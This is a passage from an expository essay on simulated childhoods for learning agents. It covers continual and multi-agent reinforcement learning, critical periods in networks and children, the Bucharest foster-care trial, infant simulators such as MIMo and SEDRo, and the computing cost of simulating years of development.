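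PackNet performed best at every level, but these agents had help that a child would not. The program gave the network the identity of the current kitchen and a separate set of outputs for each one. The equivalent in the nursery would be giving the infant separate motor outputs for its mother and the nanny. When Tomilin and colleagues tested three methods without separate outputs, scores fell to about a third.

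The length of the sequence changed the conclusions. After ten easy kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55, well within the margin of error. After a hundred, EWC scored 0.23 and Online EWC 1.45. EWC adds a new penalty for every kitchen and keeps all the old ones, while Online EWC multiplies its accumulated penalty by 0.9 before adding the next. If each kitchen contributes a penalty of 1, the total after ten kitchens is 10 for EWC and 6.5 for Online EWC. After a hundred, the totals are 100 and 10, and EWC's network has become almost impossible to change.

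A researcher who chose EWC after a trial with ten acquaintances would therefore raise a child that could hardly get to know later acquaintances, and might blame the social drive for this. Resets cannot explain this reversal, because both sequences had them. The reversal came from the amount of accumulated history, so a long series of short scenes could have exposed the problem just as well as an unbroken life.

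### Bigger teams and hidden changes

Adding agents helped only up to a point. With Online EWC in easy kitchens, one agent scored 1.03, two scored 1.61 and five scored 0.96. In medium kitchens, forgetting rose from 0.10 with three agents to 0.82 with four. All the agents were learning at once, so each added agent gave the others one more partner whose behaviour kept changing, and the shared reward made it harder to tell whose action had helped. A household of five may therefore be harder for an agent to remember than a household of two, even if each person is easy to get on with.

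Cooperation could also change while the score barely changed. Tomilin and colleagues measured how differently the agents in a team behaved by comparing how often each one chose each action. With EWC in easy kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 for soup delivery but 0.58 for this difference in behaviour. The agents still delivered the soup but had largely stopped specialising.

This measure records only how different the two agents are, so it would not change if the cook and the waiter swapped jobs completely. It can also stay high when cooperation has collapsed. Fine-tuned agents forgot nearly all their soup-making, but their behaviour remained as different from each other's as before. For a simulated family, it would be better to record directly who starts each game, who fetches and who comforts.

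In another experiment, the kitchen stayed the same and the partner changed. A single learner spent 100 million steps with each of eight frozen partners, in four kitchens. The first three partners were trained agents with deliberately incompatible habits, and the fourth was a planner that behaved roughly like a person. The last four were one that handled only onions, one that handled only plates, one that moved at random and one that stood still.

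The fine-tuned learner lost its skill with each partner almost as soon as the next arrived. In one kitchen that Tomilin and colleagues examined closely, learners with Online EWC or Online MAS still scored close to 1 or better with their earliest partners long after training with them had ended. All three learners had initially learned to work with each partner about equally well, so they differed in how well they retained those skills. However, the partners always came in the same order and the last one stood still, which may have made old skills easier to keep. A child's later companions would be more demanding.

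### When everyone learns at once

Frozen partners avoid the problem of two agents reacting to each other. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games*, tackled it by treating other learners as a source of continual change. An agent that adjusts too precisely to its partner's present habits will do badly once those habits change, so they charged each agent for the complexity of its policy:

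penalty = β × (unpredictability of actions overall − unpredictability of actions in a given situation)

Suppose an infant sees its mother half the time and its nanny the other half. If it always whimpers for one and screams for the other, its cries carry one bit of information about who is there, and the penalty is β. If it whimpers for both, the penalty is zero.

Malloy and colleagues added a rough estimate of this penalty to an existing algorithm and ran each condition five times. With β at 0.001, agents earned higher and steadier rewards in two cooperative games, one where they sent signals and one where they spread out over three targets. The penalty also helped in a competitive pushing game. It did not help in a deception game that mixed cooperation and competition, which is probably the closest of the four games to family life.

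These experiments measured reward during training, so they do not show whether an agent remembered how to deal with an earlier version of its partner. The penalty is also a problem for research on attachment, because it applies to an infant that runs to its mother and away from strangers but not to one that treats everybody alike. A large β could therefore erase the preference that the drive was supposed to produce.

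More recently, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of plasticity in groups of agents. In *Stagnant Neuron*, they trained two agents on five simple payoff games in turn and then returned them to the first. The agents' estimates of the payoffs never became as accurate as they had been the first time. In StarCraft battles with changing units, agents that returned to an old task did worse than a new network given the same amount of training. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because an agent that had merely forgotten the task should have relearned it at least as well as a beginner.

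Liu and colleagues trace the problem to stagnant neurons, units with large weights and tiny updates. They count a unit as stagnant if its updates, relative to its weights, are less than a quarter of the average for its layer. Their remedy replaces each one with three units:

output = frozen old unit + trainable new unit − frozen copy of the new unit

The two new terms cancel out at first, so behaviour stays the same, but the trainable unit can then start learning. This worked better than the other remedies tested, including continual backpropagation, which had kept the walking ant learning.

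Most of the stagnant units were in a shared network that combines the agents' individual estimates into one for the whole team. Each person in a household learns from their own rewards, so a household has no such network and the remedy may matter less. The comparison with a beginner is more useful because it would work whenever an old acquaintance comes back.

Agents that learn together can also overfit to their early coordination patterns. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026), a study of drone teams, lists this among the added dangers of learning in a group. Frequent changes of partner may help. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), 100 agents had to develop a shared language over 10 million interactions. They communicated less successfully if each pair stayed together for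 several interactions before changing partners. An infant that spends its first months with one caregiver might likewise develop signals that nobody else understands, whatever its social drives.

### A language model that organises lunches

In *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, Luo (2026) claims to show social learning without forgetting in a language model. The model coordinates several simulated characters in tasks such as arranging a team lunch or settling a dispute over a birthday budget. In a "wake" phase, it acts and collects experience. In a "sleep" phase, the program turns that experience into preferences between better and worse choices, then uses them to update the model's weights. It trains the choice of action separately from the choice of words. In the "deploy" phase, the updated model returns to the social world and the cycle starts again.

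Luo tested a model with 7 billion parameters before and after this training. The tests used eight scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The first round used only the easy scenarios, the second added the medium ones, and the third added the hard ones. Each model played 45 episodes. To pass an episode, it had to complete at least half the goals and reach a minimum score for social skill.

The training scheme seems to help with these tasks. The trained model passed 64.4 percent of episodes, compared with 37.8 percent for the untrained model and 60 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Simpler training methods did worse than the full scheme, with 48.9 percent for imitating good examples and zero for one standard form of preference training.

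The evidence about forgetting is much weaker. Luo reports zero forgetting because the trained model passed five of six easy episodes (83 percent) in all three rounds. But the untrained model passed none, then two, then three of six, although it learned nothing between rounds. With so few episodes, chance could hide a good deal of forgetting. The rounds also appear to test a model whose training was already complete, so it would have had no opportunity to forget. When Luo replaced the three rounds with a single static test, all five reported scores stayed the same.

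Each scenario is also self-contained, so a model can pass by organising a good lunch whether or not anyone trusts it more than they did at the previous lunch.

### What the games leave out

The agents in a standard Overcooked kitchen have identical bodies and the same goal. A mother can pick her infant up, leave the room or end the game, but the infant can do none of these. Tomilin and colleagues tested a version in which one agent could not carry plates and the other could not carry onions, and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.68. But those two agents needed each other equally, whereas a mother can do her own tasks without her infant's help.

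Unequal power would probably make adaptation one-sided. In the sandpit example, suppose the playmate is an adult who adjusts q by only a thousandth of the way each time. The child would have to choose the swing on 183 afternoons, mostly alone, before that became the better option. A child with a short horizon will go where the adult goes. An observer might attribute this to an innate drive to follow adults, even though the same child would have led a more flexible playmate.

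The games are also short. A hundred kitchens took 10 billion steps in total, equal to about 63 years in the nursery at 158 million waking steps a year. But 2,048 copies of each kitchen ran in parallel, so each copy lasted only about 49,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is less than an hour and a half, and no relationship in the experiment lasted longer.

Real partners also age while they adapt. A grandmother may walk more slowly each year and also come less eagerly because the infant bites. The infant can stop biting but can't change her age, so it would help to tell the two causes apart. Frozen partners give it no reason to learn this.

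Whether an agent learns about its partner may depend on how much influence it has over that partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a short-term memory to cook with partners who were fast at one job and slow at another. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent watched its partner work. They were much more accurate when the agent could decide which job its partner did. An infant with no influence over its caregivers might therefore learn little about how they differ.

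People in a family also leave and come back. In MEAL, an old partner reappears only for testing and has not changed. The Hanabi experiments come closer to a reunion because they include brief practice with old partners, but they measure only how well the two play together, and a person can play well with someone they don't recognise or like.

### A reunion test

Suppose a simulated grandmother lives with the infant for six months and rolls it a ball when it claps. She then goes away for a month, and a sitter takes over who rolls the ball only when the infant waves. The sitter touches the infant as much as the grandmother did, and by the end of the month the infant plays as well with her as it did with the grandmother. When the grandmother returns, the researcher saves the infant's state and runs each part of the test on a separate copy, so that what the infant learns in one part can't affect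 another.

The first test is whether the infant recognises the grandmother. She sits still and silent, and a probe of a frozen copy of the infant is used to distinguish her from a new person of similar age, as in the earlier check on whether an infant still recognises its mother. An infant of the same age that has never met the grandmother is a better comparison than a newborn, because months of looking at people may make any infant good at telling faces apart.

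To test skill, the researcher lets the infant play with four visitors:

- the grandmother, who responds to clapping
- a stranger who responds to clapping
- a visitor with the grandmother's face and voice who responds to waving
- a stranger who responds to waving

If the infant claps at both visitors who look like the grandmother and waves at both strangers, it has linked the clapping game to her. If it waves at everyone, the sitter's game has replaced hers. Another copy of the infant then keeps learning as it plays with the grandmother, and the researcher counts the updates it needs to regain its old score. The researcher also counts the updates needed to reach the same score by an infant that knows the sitter's game but has never met the grandmother. If the first infant needs 50 updates and the second needs 400, much of the first infant's skill had survived, even if its first few games went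 badly.

To test preference, the researcher has the grandmother and the sitter sit at opposite ends of the room with their hands in their laps, without responding to anything. The researcher records whom a frozen copy of the infant approaches, then has the two switch places and repeats the trial. Because the infant got equal touch from both and played equally well with both, a consistent choice of the grandmother is hard to explain by skill or recent reward. To link this preference to an innate drive, the researcher also needs infants raised the same way without the drive, and several infants of each kind, because individuals can differ a good deal by chance.

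| Recognises her | Plays well with her | Prefers her | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Memory survived, but the drive left no lasting preference |
| Yes | No | Yes | The preference outlasted the shared game |
| No | Yes | No | The infant remembers the game but not the person |
| No | No | No | General forgetting, so the test says little about the drive |

The grandmother's month away may have changed her too. The researcher should run the reunion once with the grandmother who kept learning elsewhere, and once with a copy saved on the day she left. If the infant plays well only with the saved copy, it has remembered her correctly and she is the one who has changed. The researcher should compare only the first few games of each reunion, because after that the infant and the grandmother will be adapting to each other again.

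## Studies of sensitive periods and simulators with growing bodies

The reunion test measures what the infant retains after a month apart from the grandmother, but the result may depend on the infant's age when she leaves. A sensitive period in a simulated infant could be an accident of its network or something the designer added, so the first evidence that timing matters should come from real children.

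### Foster care in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, was the first randomised trial of foster care for children living in institutions. *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization* (Bos, Zeanah and colleagues, 2011) describes its design and early results. The researchers enrolled 136 children younger than 31 months from six institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project recruited, trained and supported, and the other half stayed in their usual care. The foster children moved at an average age of 22 months, with a range of 6 to 31 months.

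Romania had almost no foster care at the time, and the researchers agreed not to interfere if the authorities later moved a child out of an institution. By the time of the review, only 20 of the 68 children assigned to usual care still lived in an institution. The analysis counted every child in their randomly assigned group, so it probably understates the benefit of living with a family.

To measure attachment, the researchers filmed each child in short episodes with a caregiver and a stranger. A securely attached child explores the toys while the caregiver is there and goes to her for comfort after a separation. Before the foster placements, 19 percent of the institutionalised children were securely attached to their favourite caregiver, compared with 74 percent of children who lived with their own parents. At 42 months, the figures were 18 percent for the children assigned to usual care,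 49 percent for the foster group and 65 percent for children who had never lived in an institution.

Foster care helped more with withdrawal than with indiscriminate friendliness. Some institutionalised children were withdrawn and sought little comfort from anyone. In the foster group, these signs fell to the level of family-raised children by 30 months and stayed there. Other children were friendly to everyone and would walk off with a stranger. On this measure, the foster group did significantly better than the usual-care group only at 42 months. When the children were 54 months old, an unfamiliar researcher came to the door and invited each of them outside. Most of the usual-care group went with him, but almost none of the family-raised children did.

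Byrnes's sketch of the fear of strangers does not easily explain this persistence. Its predictors never stop learning, so a child who learned in an institution that all adults are much alike should unlearn this in a family. Either the unlearning takes years or some part of the reaction has a sensitive period that the sketch omits.

Children who moved to foster care before they were 24 months old later showed fewer signs of indiscriminate friendliness than those who moved after. In follow-ups to ages 16 to 18, which covered intelligence, growth and mental health, the foster group as a whole kept its advantage, but the extra benefit of moving early had faded. By then, whether a child had stayed with the same foster family mattered more than age at placement.

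Children were randomly assigned to foster care, but their age at the move was not randomized, so the evidence about age is much weaker than the evidence about foster care. Nearly all the children had entered institutions soon after birth. A child who moved at 10 months had therefore spent about 10 months in an institution and had 32 months with a family before the test at 42 months. A child who moved at 30 months had spent about three times as long in an institution and had only 12 months with a family before the test. If the first child did better, the reason might be her shorter time in the institution or her longer time with a family, rather than her age at the move.

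The results are evidence against a strict window that closes very early. Half the foster group became securely attached, although the average child moved into foster care shortly before its second birthday. A gosling's window, in Byrnes's account, closes within a day. The project can't show whether a child's window closes later, because no child moved after the age of about two and a half. It also can't show what a complete absence of care would do, because the institutions had caregivers, though far too few.

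A simulation could separate the effect of the age at which deprivation occurs from the effect of its length. One infant could have staff who change every shift from birth to six months, and another could have them from twelve to eighteen months. Both would have a devoted caregiver the rest of the time. The researcher would test each infant a year after its deprivation ended. Because the infants would be tested at different ages, each would need a comparison infant of the same age that had never had changing staff.

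### Networks that never recover from a blur

Such an experiment assumes that the learning algorithm doesn't create sensitive periods of its own, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that it can. They were imitating infant cataracts, which can permanently weaken a child's sight if surgeons remove them too late.

Achille and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten kinds of object. For the first part of training, they blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the whole collection. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp pictures, and it made up to three times as many errors.

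They also applied 40 epochs of blur at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and hardly any once performance had levelled off. Experiments on kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days had produced a similarly shaped curve.

The network soon recovered from other changes, such as seeing every picture upside down or learning the wrong names for the objects, once the pictures or names returned to normal. Replacing the pictures with random noise also did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues reason that noise contains no information about pictures, while blurred pictures contain enough to train the network to do without fine detail.

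If the same holds in the nursery, a misleading first few months would be worse than empty ones. For example, if everyone who cares for the infant wore the same mask for half a year, the infant might learn to ignore small differences between faces and keep ignoring them after the masks came off. An infant that spent those months in the dark might do better. This is an extrapolation from learning on a fixed collection of photographs, which is not how either infant would learn.

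To look for a cause, Achille and colleagues tracked the network's Fisher information, which EWC uses to measure each weight's importance when protecting old skills. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though the network was still slowly improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A network trained on blurred pictures relied mostly on its upper layers, which deal with overall shape. If the pictures became sharp early enough, it came to rely more on its middle layers, but sharpening them after the critical period hardly changed how much it relied on each layer.

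A falling learning rate could have produced a similar effect. In the main experiment, the rate dropped by 3 percent per epoch, so after 60 epochs it had fallen to 16 percent of its starting value. But Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. The damage was worse in networks with more layers. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports the same pattern in networks with two inputs, like two eyes, when only one input was blurred at first.

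### A second language that arrives late

Language is the best-known case of a critical period in people. Those who start a second language after childhood usually become less proficient than those who start earlier. Young children who emigrate can lose their first language entirely, but adults rarely do. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary learning alone can produce both effects.

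They trained two small language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, from random weights on either German or Finnish and on English, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models trained on the two languages alternately from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others made six passes through the first language and then six through the second, like someone who emigrates and never hears the old language again.

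The models differed from people in both respects. Those that started English late became at least as good at it as those that learned both languages together, and often slightly better. They also forgot nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped. Training for 48 passes per language instead of six didn't prevent this.

Constantinescu and colleagues then used EWC to protect the first language once training on the second began. The models now kept much of their first language and learned the second badly, so both human effects appeared together. In the longer runs, extra training on English hardly helped, because the EWC penalty limited how much the models could learn.

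This shows that one loss of flexibility can produce both effects, but not that it explains either of them in people. Constantinescu and colleagues were free to set the strength of EWC, and they chose the value at which the models ended up about equally good at both languages. They also restarted the learning rate at the beginning of the second language, as engineers usually do when they retrain a model. They acknowledge that this may have made the late learners artificially flexible. A model whose learning rate had kept falling might have struggled with English even without EWC.

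### Lasting damage and complete forgetting

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the effects of early training last. A network trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs still performed worse after 160 epochs of sharp ones than a network without the blurred training, but a language model trained for 48 passes on German text could lose nearly all of its German.

The results are easier to reconcile if a new language is more like upside-down pictures than blurred ones. Much of what a model learns from German text, such as keeping track of earlier words, is also useful for English. When Constantinescu and colleagues tested a dozen kinds of first-language training, Java, a programming language, prepared GPT-2 for an English grammar test better than most human languages did. The late learner can therefore reuse its existing features and change what it does with them. The network trained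 on blurred pictures lacks features it needs, and by the time it sees sharp pictures, it has learned to work without those features.

If this is right, early experience may permanently affect what a simulated infant can perceive but have little lasting effect on whom it prefers. An infant raised among people wearing masks might never learn to tell faces apart well. One raised by its grandmother might later forget her as completely as the model forgot German. Nobody has tested both kinds of change in a network that learns from a social reward. Constantinescu and colleagues also did not degrade the first language, so we don't know whether garbled early text would do lasting harm to a language model.

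A designer who wants an infant's first attachment to last will probably have to add something that preserves it, such as the closing window in Byrnes's imprinting circuit or the frozen weights of the virtual fish. Sensitive periods may also arise when the designer doesn't want them.

### Four things a stage can change

A developmental stage can involve changes to the body, the senses, the learning rate or the drives. Suppose a simulated infant starts following its mother around the house at eight months. It may have wanted to all along but only now be strong enough to crawl. Its sight may have improved enough for it to recognise her across the room. A higher learning rate may have let it pick up the habit quickly. Or a new drive, such as a fear of being alone, may have just switched on.

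All four explanations predict the same behaviour, and only the last involves a social drive. To choose between them, the researcher can save the infant's state just before the changes and run several copies, each with only one of the four changes. A copy with the new drive and the old body can't crawl after its mother, but it may cry when she leaves. If the copy with only the stronger body follows her as much as an infant with all four changes does, the new drive isn't needed to explain why it follows her.

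The changes can also depend on one another. A fear of strangers, for instance, may have no effect in an infant whose sight is too blurred to tell a stranger from its mother. A complete test would therefore include every combination, which is 2⁴ = 16 combinations for four changes that are each present or absent.

The sensitive-period experiments each changed only one of the four factors. Achille and colleagues changed the senses, and Constantinescu and colleagues changed how easily the network could learn, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. Simulators built for research on child development change more than one at once.

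### MIMo, SEDRo and the growing vehicles

MIMo is a virtual infant with a jointed body, two eyes and touch sensors across its skin. The original version had the proportions of an 18-month-old. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version that can be set to any age from birth to 24 months. The size of each body part is fitted to measurements of real children, and its strength is proportional to its volume. The resulting height, weight and head size closely follow World Health Organization data.

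MIMo's eyesight also improves with age. The program splits each image into coarse and fine patterns and weakens the fine ones:

share of contrast kept = 1 − f/a, or zero if f is greater than a

Here f is the fineness of the pattern, measured in stripes per degree of vision, and a is the finest pattern an infant of that age can see. If a is 2, a pattern with one stripe per degree keeps half its contrast. If a rises to 10, the same pattern keeps 90 percent. A young MIMo might therefore see that somebody is in the doorway but not who it is, much like the network that learned from blurred pictures.

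López and colleagues tested the growing muscles by switching them on at full strength while MIMo lay on its back. MIMo lifted its head and leg faster at older simulated ages, and it managed both at a younger age than real infants do. This test involved no learning. In a separate experiment, MIMo learned by reinforcement to reach for a fixed target with its right hand, over 500,000 training epochs. It still succeeded when its sensory signals were delayed by 200 milliseconds, but the delay made learning slower and its movements shakier.

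Researchers set MIMo's age at the start of an experiment, and López and colleagues report no agent that grew older while it learned. A laboratory could stop the program every simulated week, load a slightly older body and continue with the same network, but it would have to check that the network still worked with each new body. MIMo also has no caregiver yet, though López and colleagues want to add social partners.

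*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated environment that includes a mother and takes an infant from the womb to the age of 12 months. The fetus sees nothing, the newborn sees only nearby things clearly, and the infant's muscles gradually become strong enough for crawling and then walking. The simulator gives no rewards. It might output the amount of food in the infant's stomach, for example, and the researcher's learning program has to turn that into a reward. This is convenient for testing innate drives, since a researcher could add a social drive without changing the environment.

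The mother replays movements that actors performed in a motion-capture studio. Some of her actions follow a schedule, and others respond to what the infant does, such as cooing or touching a toy. She can't hold a back-and-forth conversation, so the simulation stops at the infant's first birthday. Because she replays recordings, she also couldn't grow tired of false alarms unless someone recorded an actor responding that way.

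Pothula and colleagues planned to measure progress with standard tests from infant research, and had built one, in which the infant watches a moving rod. They call SEDRo a work in progress and do not report that any agent has learned anything in it.

A Braitenberg vehicle is a simple imaginary robot whose sensors connect more or less directly to its motors, so that it might turn towards or away from a light. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* (Dvoretskii, Gong and colleagues, 2020) introduced three versions in which the connections develop, with behaviour ranging from simple reactions to something like the movement of a flock.

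Alicea, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Embodied Learning Using Developmental Braitenberg Vehicles*, add an explicit critical period. New nerve cells appear between the sensors and motors, and a genetic algorithm connects them by making random changes and keeping the networks that work best. The rate of random changes is high during the critical period, then drops to nearly zero. The vehicle then learns on the finished network by strengthening connections between cells that are active together. In the group's earlier work, vehicles learned to associate smells with tastes in this way.

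Alicea and colleagues argue that the timing of the critical period should matter. An early period would leave more time to learn on a stable network and produce similar vehicles, while a late one would produce more varied networks with less time to learn. This is plausible, but they illustrate the network's growth with invented data and don't compare early and late periods. The genetic algorithm also has to test many candidate networks, so the growing phase looks more like a search through many possible infants than part of one infant's life.

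| System | What changes with age | What an agent has learned in it |
|---|---|---|
| MIMo | Body and senses | To reach for a target, with no growth during training |
| SEDRo | Body and senses | Nothing reported |
| Developmental Braitenberg vehicles | The network's wiring and how fast it changes | To associate smells with tastes, after the network stopped growing |

None of these publications describes a single agent that learned as it went through all the stages. None of the systems switches a social drive on or off at a given age, though SEDRo would allow it.

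### Stages by age or by competence

Researchers have to decide when each stage of a simulated childhood begins. The simplest schedule goes by age, so every infant can crawl at eight months, whether or not it is ready. SEDRo also allows a more flexible schedule, in which researchers can respond to a failed milestone by replaying the relevant experiences until the infant passes.

A timetable set by age starts each stage at the same age for every infant, which makes comparisons easier. But a slow learner may be far from ready when the next stage begins. If the infant hasn't learned to recognise its mother by the time its fear of strangers switches on, it will be afraid of her too. The fear drive would then appear to have failed, even though the timetable caused the problem.

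Waiting for competence avoids this problem but can spoil the comparison between infants with and without the drive. Suppose strangers begin to visit once the infant reliably crawls to its mother. An infant with a reward for touch might reach this milestone at five months and one without it at nine. By their first birthdays, the first has known strangers for seven months and the second for three, so any difference in how they treat strangers could come from the four extra months. An infant that never reached the milestone would never meet a stranger.

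The researcher could choose a milestone that doesn't involve people, such as crawling to a toy, though the drive may affect that as well. A safer method is to record when the infant with the drive enters each stage and use the same dates for the infant without it. Some pairs should instead follow the dates of the infant without the drive, in case one timetable suits one kind of infant better.

Replaying experiences until the infant passes also brings back some of the effects of a reset. This does little harm if the lesson is about a rod behind a box. But if the lesson is about a stranger's first visit, either the stranger remembers the earlier attempts and the visit is no longer the first, or the stranger has forgotten them and the infant's history is wrong, because it includes meetings the stranger doesn't remember.

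Biology doesn't settle whether a simulation should time development by age or by experience. Bodies grow largely with age, but Achille and colleagues cite research in which cats raised in the dark had a longer critical period for vision than cats raised in the light, so at least some sensitive periods seem to depend on experience. A simulation could reasonably let the body grow with age and tie sensitive periods to the amount of relevant experience. For example, a sensitive period for attachment might end after a thousand hours of company instead of after a fixed number of days.

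### Changing the order of the stages

One experiment can test two predictions of the hypothesis that stages matter because early learning shapes later learning. Changing the order of the stages should change the adult agent, and this effect should disappear if the agent starts each stage with a new network.

Every infant lives for a year, divided into three four-month stages of about 53 million steps each. In the lap stage, it can't crawl, its sight is blurred and its mother carries it around. In the floor stage, it crawls and sees clearly. Half the infants start with the lap stage, and the other half start with the floor stage, which no real child could do. In the last stage, all the infants have the floor body, clear sight and a newly active fear of strangers. They all spend equal time in each stage, so the order of the first two stages is the only planned difference.

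The researcher repeats this with three kinds of learner. The first keeps one network all year and learns at a constant rate. The second also keeps its network, but EWC protects its important weights after the first four months. The third gets a new random network at the start of every stage, while the household carries on and remembers everything. In every condition, half the infants are rewarded for touch from birth and half never are. Each of the resulting twelve groups needs perhaps ten infants, because even virtual fish with identical upbringings turned out very differently.

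During the last stage, a stranger visits and the researcher records how much of the visit each infant spends close to its mother. If infants with the touch reward spend 50 percent of the visit near her and infants without the reward spend 20 percent, the reward has an effect of 30 percentage points. If the figures are 35 and 20 percent when the stages are reversed, the effect is only 15 points, so it depends partly on the order of the stages.

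| Order matters with one network at a constant rate | Order matters with EWC | Order matters with new networks | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Order has little influence on this drive |
| No | Yes | No | The designer created a sensitive period by adding EWC |
| Yes | Yes | No | Early learning shapes the network even without EWC |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The household's memory carries at least part of the effect |

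The researcher can check the last explanation by also returning the household to its original state at the start of each stage. An infant with a new network would then enter the last stage in the same situation after either order, so any remaining difference must come from chance or a mistake in the program.

Infants that had the floor stage first have just spent four months being carried, and they may stay close to their mother just out of habit. This habit should fade over the last stage, so the researcher should repeat the visit every month and continue the simulation for another year if the difference persists. These infants may also have forgotten how to crawl. Before the first stranger arrives, the researcher should check that each infant can crawl to a toy across the room, since it needs to be able to crawl to reach its mother.

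## Estimates of what a simulated childhood costs

The experiment that changes the order of the stages needs twelve groups of ten infants, each living for a year. That is 120 lives of about 158 million steps, or 18.9 billion steps in all. A laboratory can divide the lives among as many computers as it can afford, because nothing that happens in one household affects another. It can't divide the months of a single life in the same way, because the second month starts from whatever state the first month left behind. Total computation and waiting time therefore need separate estimates:

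total computation = number of lives × steps per life × computation per step

shortest wait = steps per life ÷ steps per second in one life

If a computer advances one household by 1,000 steps a second, a simulated year takes 1.8 days. A laboratory would need 219 days to run all 120 lives on one such computer. With 120 computers it would need 1.8 days, and adding more would not reduce that time.

### Five years for a small agent

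A five-year childhood contains 788 million steps, which take 9 days to simulate at 1,000 steps a second and 91 days at 100. A researcher who tests eight candidate drives by raising ten infants with each, all from different random starting weights, would need to simulate 80 lives, or 63 billion steps. This would take one computer two years at the faster speed and 20 years at the slower one. Eighty computers running one life each would finish in 9 or 91 days.

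The virtual chicks that learned to group together had one million steps each, equivalent to a little over two waking days. One five-year childhood would take as many steps as raising 788 such chicks.

Both speeds have to include the time the agent spends learning. In the AgarCL experiments, a SAC agent took more than seven days to process 160 million frames, which is at most about 265 frames a second. At that pace, five simulated years would take over a month.

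The price is modest by comparison. The H100, a chip that many laboratories use to train neural networks, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, giving each infant its own H100 for nine days would cost about $600 per life and about $48,000 for all 80, or ten times as much at the slower speed. These figures are probably too high, since a small network uses only a fraction of the chip.

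### One fast world or thousands of slow ones

Many published speeds are far above 1,000 steps a second, but most are totals across thousands of simulated worlds. A graphics chip, or GPU, does the same operation on many numbers at once, so it can advance many copies of a world together. *Kamino* (2026), which describes a physics simulator for jointed machines, defines throughput as steps per second multiplied by the number of parallel worlds. The simulator's throughput levels off at a few thousand worlds, when the GPU is fully used.

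*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of nine games in which private and shared interests conflict. In one, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. A single world of Clean Up ran at 2,700 steps a second in the original software and 1,100 in a new version for GPUs. With 4,096 worlds on one GPU, the total rose to 610,000 steps a second, but each world advanced only about 149. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) made similar measurements for other games, including Overcooked and a simplified StarCraft. The table uses the faster software for the single worlds.

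| Game | Steps per second, one world | Steps per second, all parallel worlds | Five years in one world | Five years in each parallel world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 3.4 million in 4,096 worlds | 18 hours | 11 days |
| Overcooked | 3,600 | 17 million in 10,000 worlds | 2.5 days | 5.4 days |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 610,000 in 4,096 worlds | 3.4 days | 61 days |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | 150 | 190,000 in 10,000 worlds | 61 days | 480 days |

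The agents in these tests acted at random, so the times exclude learning. A GPU is often a poor choice for simulating a single life. The original software ran one world of Guo and colleagues' games about two to six times as fast as the GPU version. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) also reports that a single world in ordinary Python sometimes runs faster than its GPU-ready equivalent.

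The difference is larger for realistic bodies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a total of 150,000 steps a second for 16,384 simulated robot hands on one GPU, or about nine steps a second for each hand. At that rate, a simulated infant making ten decisions a second would grow up slightly slower than real time.

As with the hundred kitchens, a large total of simulated time can be made up of many short lives. Guo and colleagues report training on Coins for a billion steps within three hours, which would be more than six years in the nursery. But if 4,096 worlds had shared those steps equally, each would have run for less than seven hours of subjective time. *Assistax* (2025), a set of tasks in which a robot assists a person, reports that a typical training run completes 40 million steps in about 20 minutes. The run is split across 1,024 worlds, so each robot and person spend about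 65 minutes together at the nursery's pace.

Parallel worlds are much more useful when each has its own learner. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 separate training runs of a simple game on one GPU in 198 seconds, while older software needed 70 minutes for a single run. A laboratory could raise all 80 infants side by side this way. Tomilin and colleagues built their kitchens on Rutherford's software, which let them train on a hundred kitchens in a few hours.

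A very simple world can also be fast without parallel copies. Tang and colleagues report up to 100,000 steps a second for Forager, their mushroom-collecting grid, so five years would take 2.2 hours plus the time for learning. Forager's memory use stays constant, whereas Jelly Bean World gradually slows down as the agent explores and more of the map has to be stored. A simulated household could also slow down if its members kept a record of everything that happened, so that the fifth year took longer to run than the first.

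### An infant with skin and eyes

MIMo, the virtual infant with a jointed body, is a better guide to how much computing time studying touch would take. *MIMo* (Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that one simulated second took 0.69 real seconds on an older desktop computer while the original version moved at random near two objects. At that speed, five years of twelve-hour waking days, or 78.8 million seconds, would take about 630 days. More realistic muscles add 0.8 milliseconds to each of the 200 physics steps in a simulated second, which raises the total to about 780 days.

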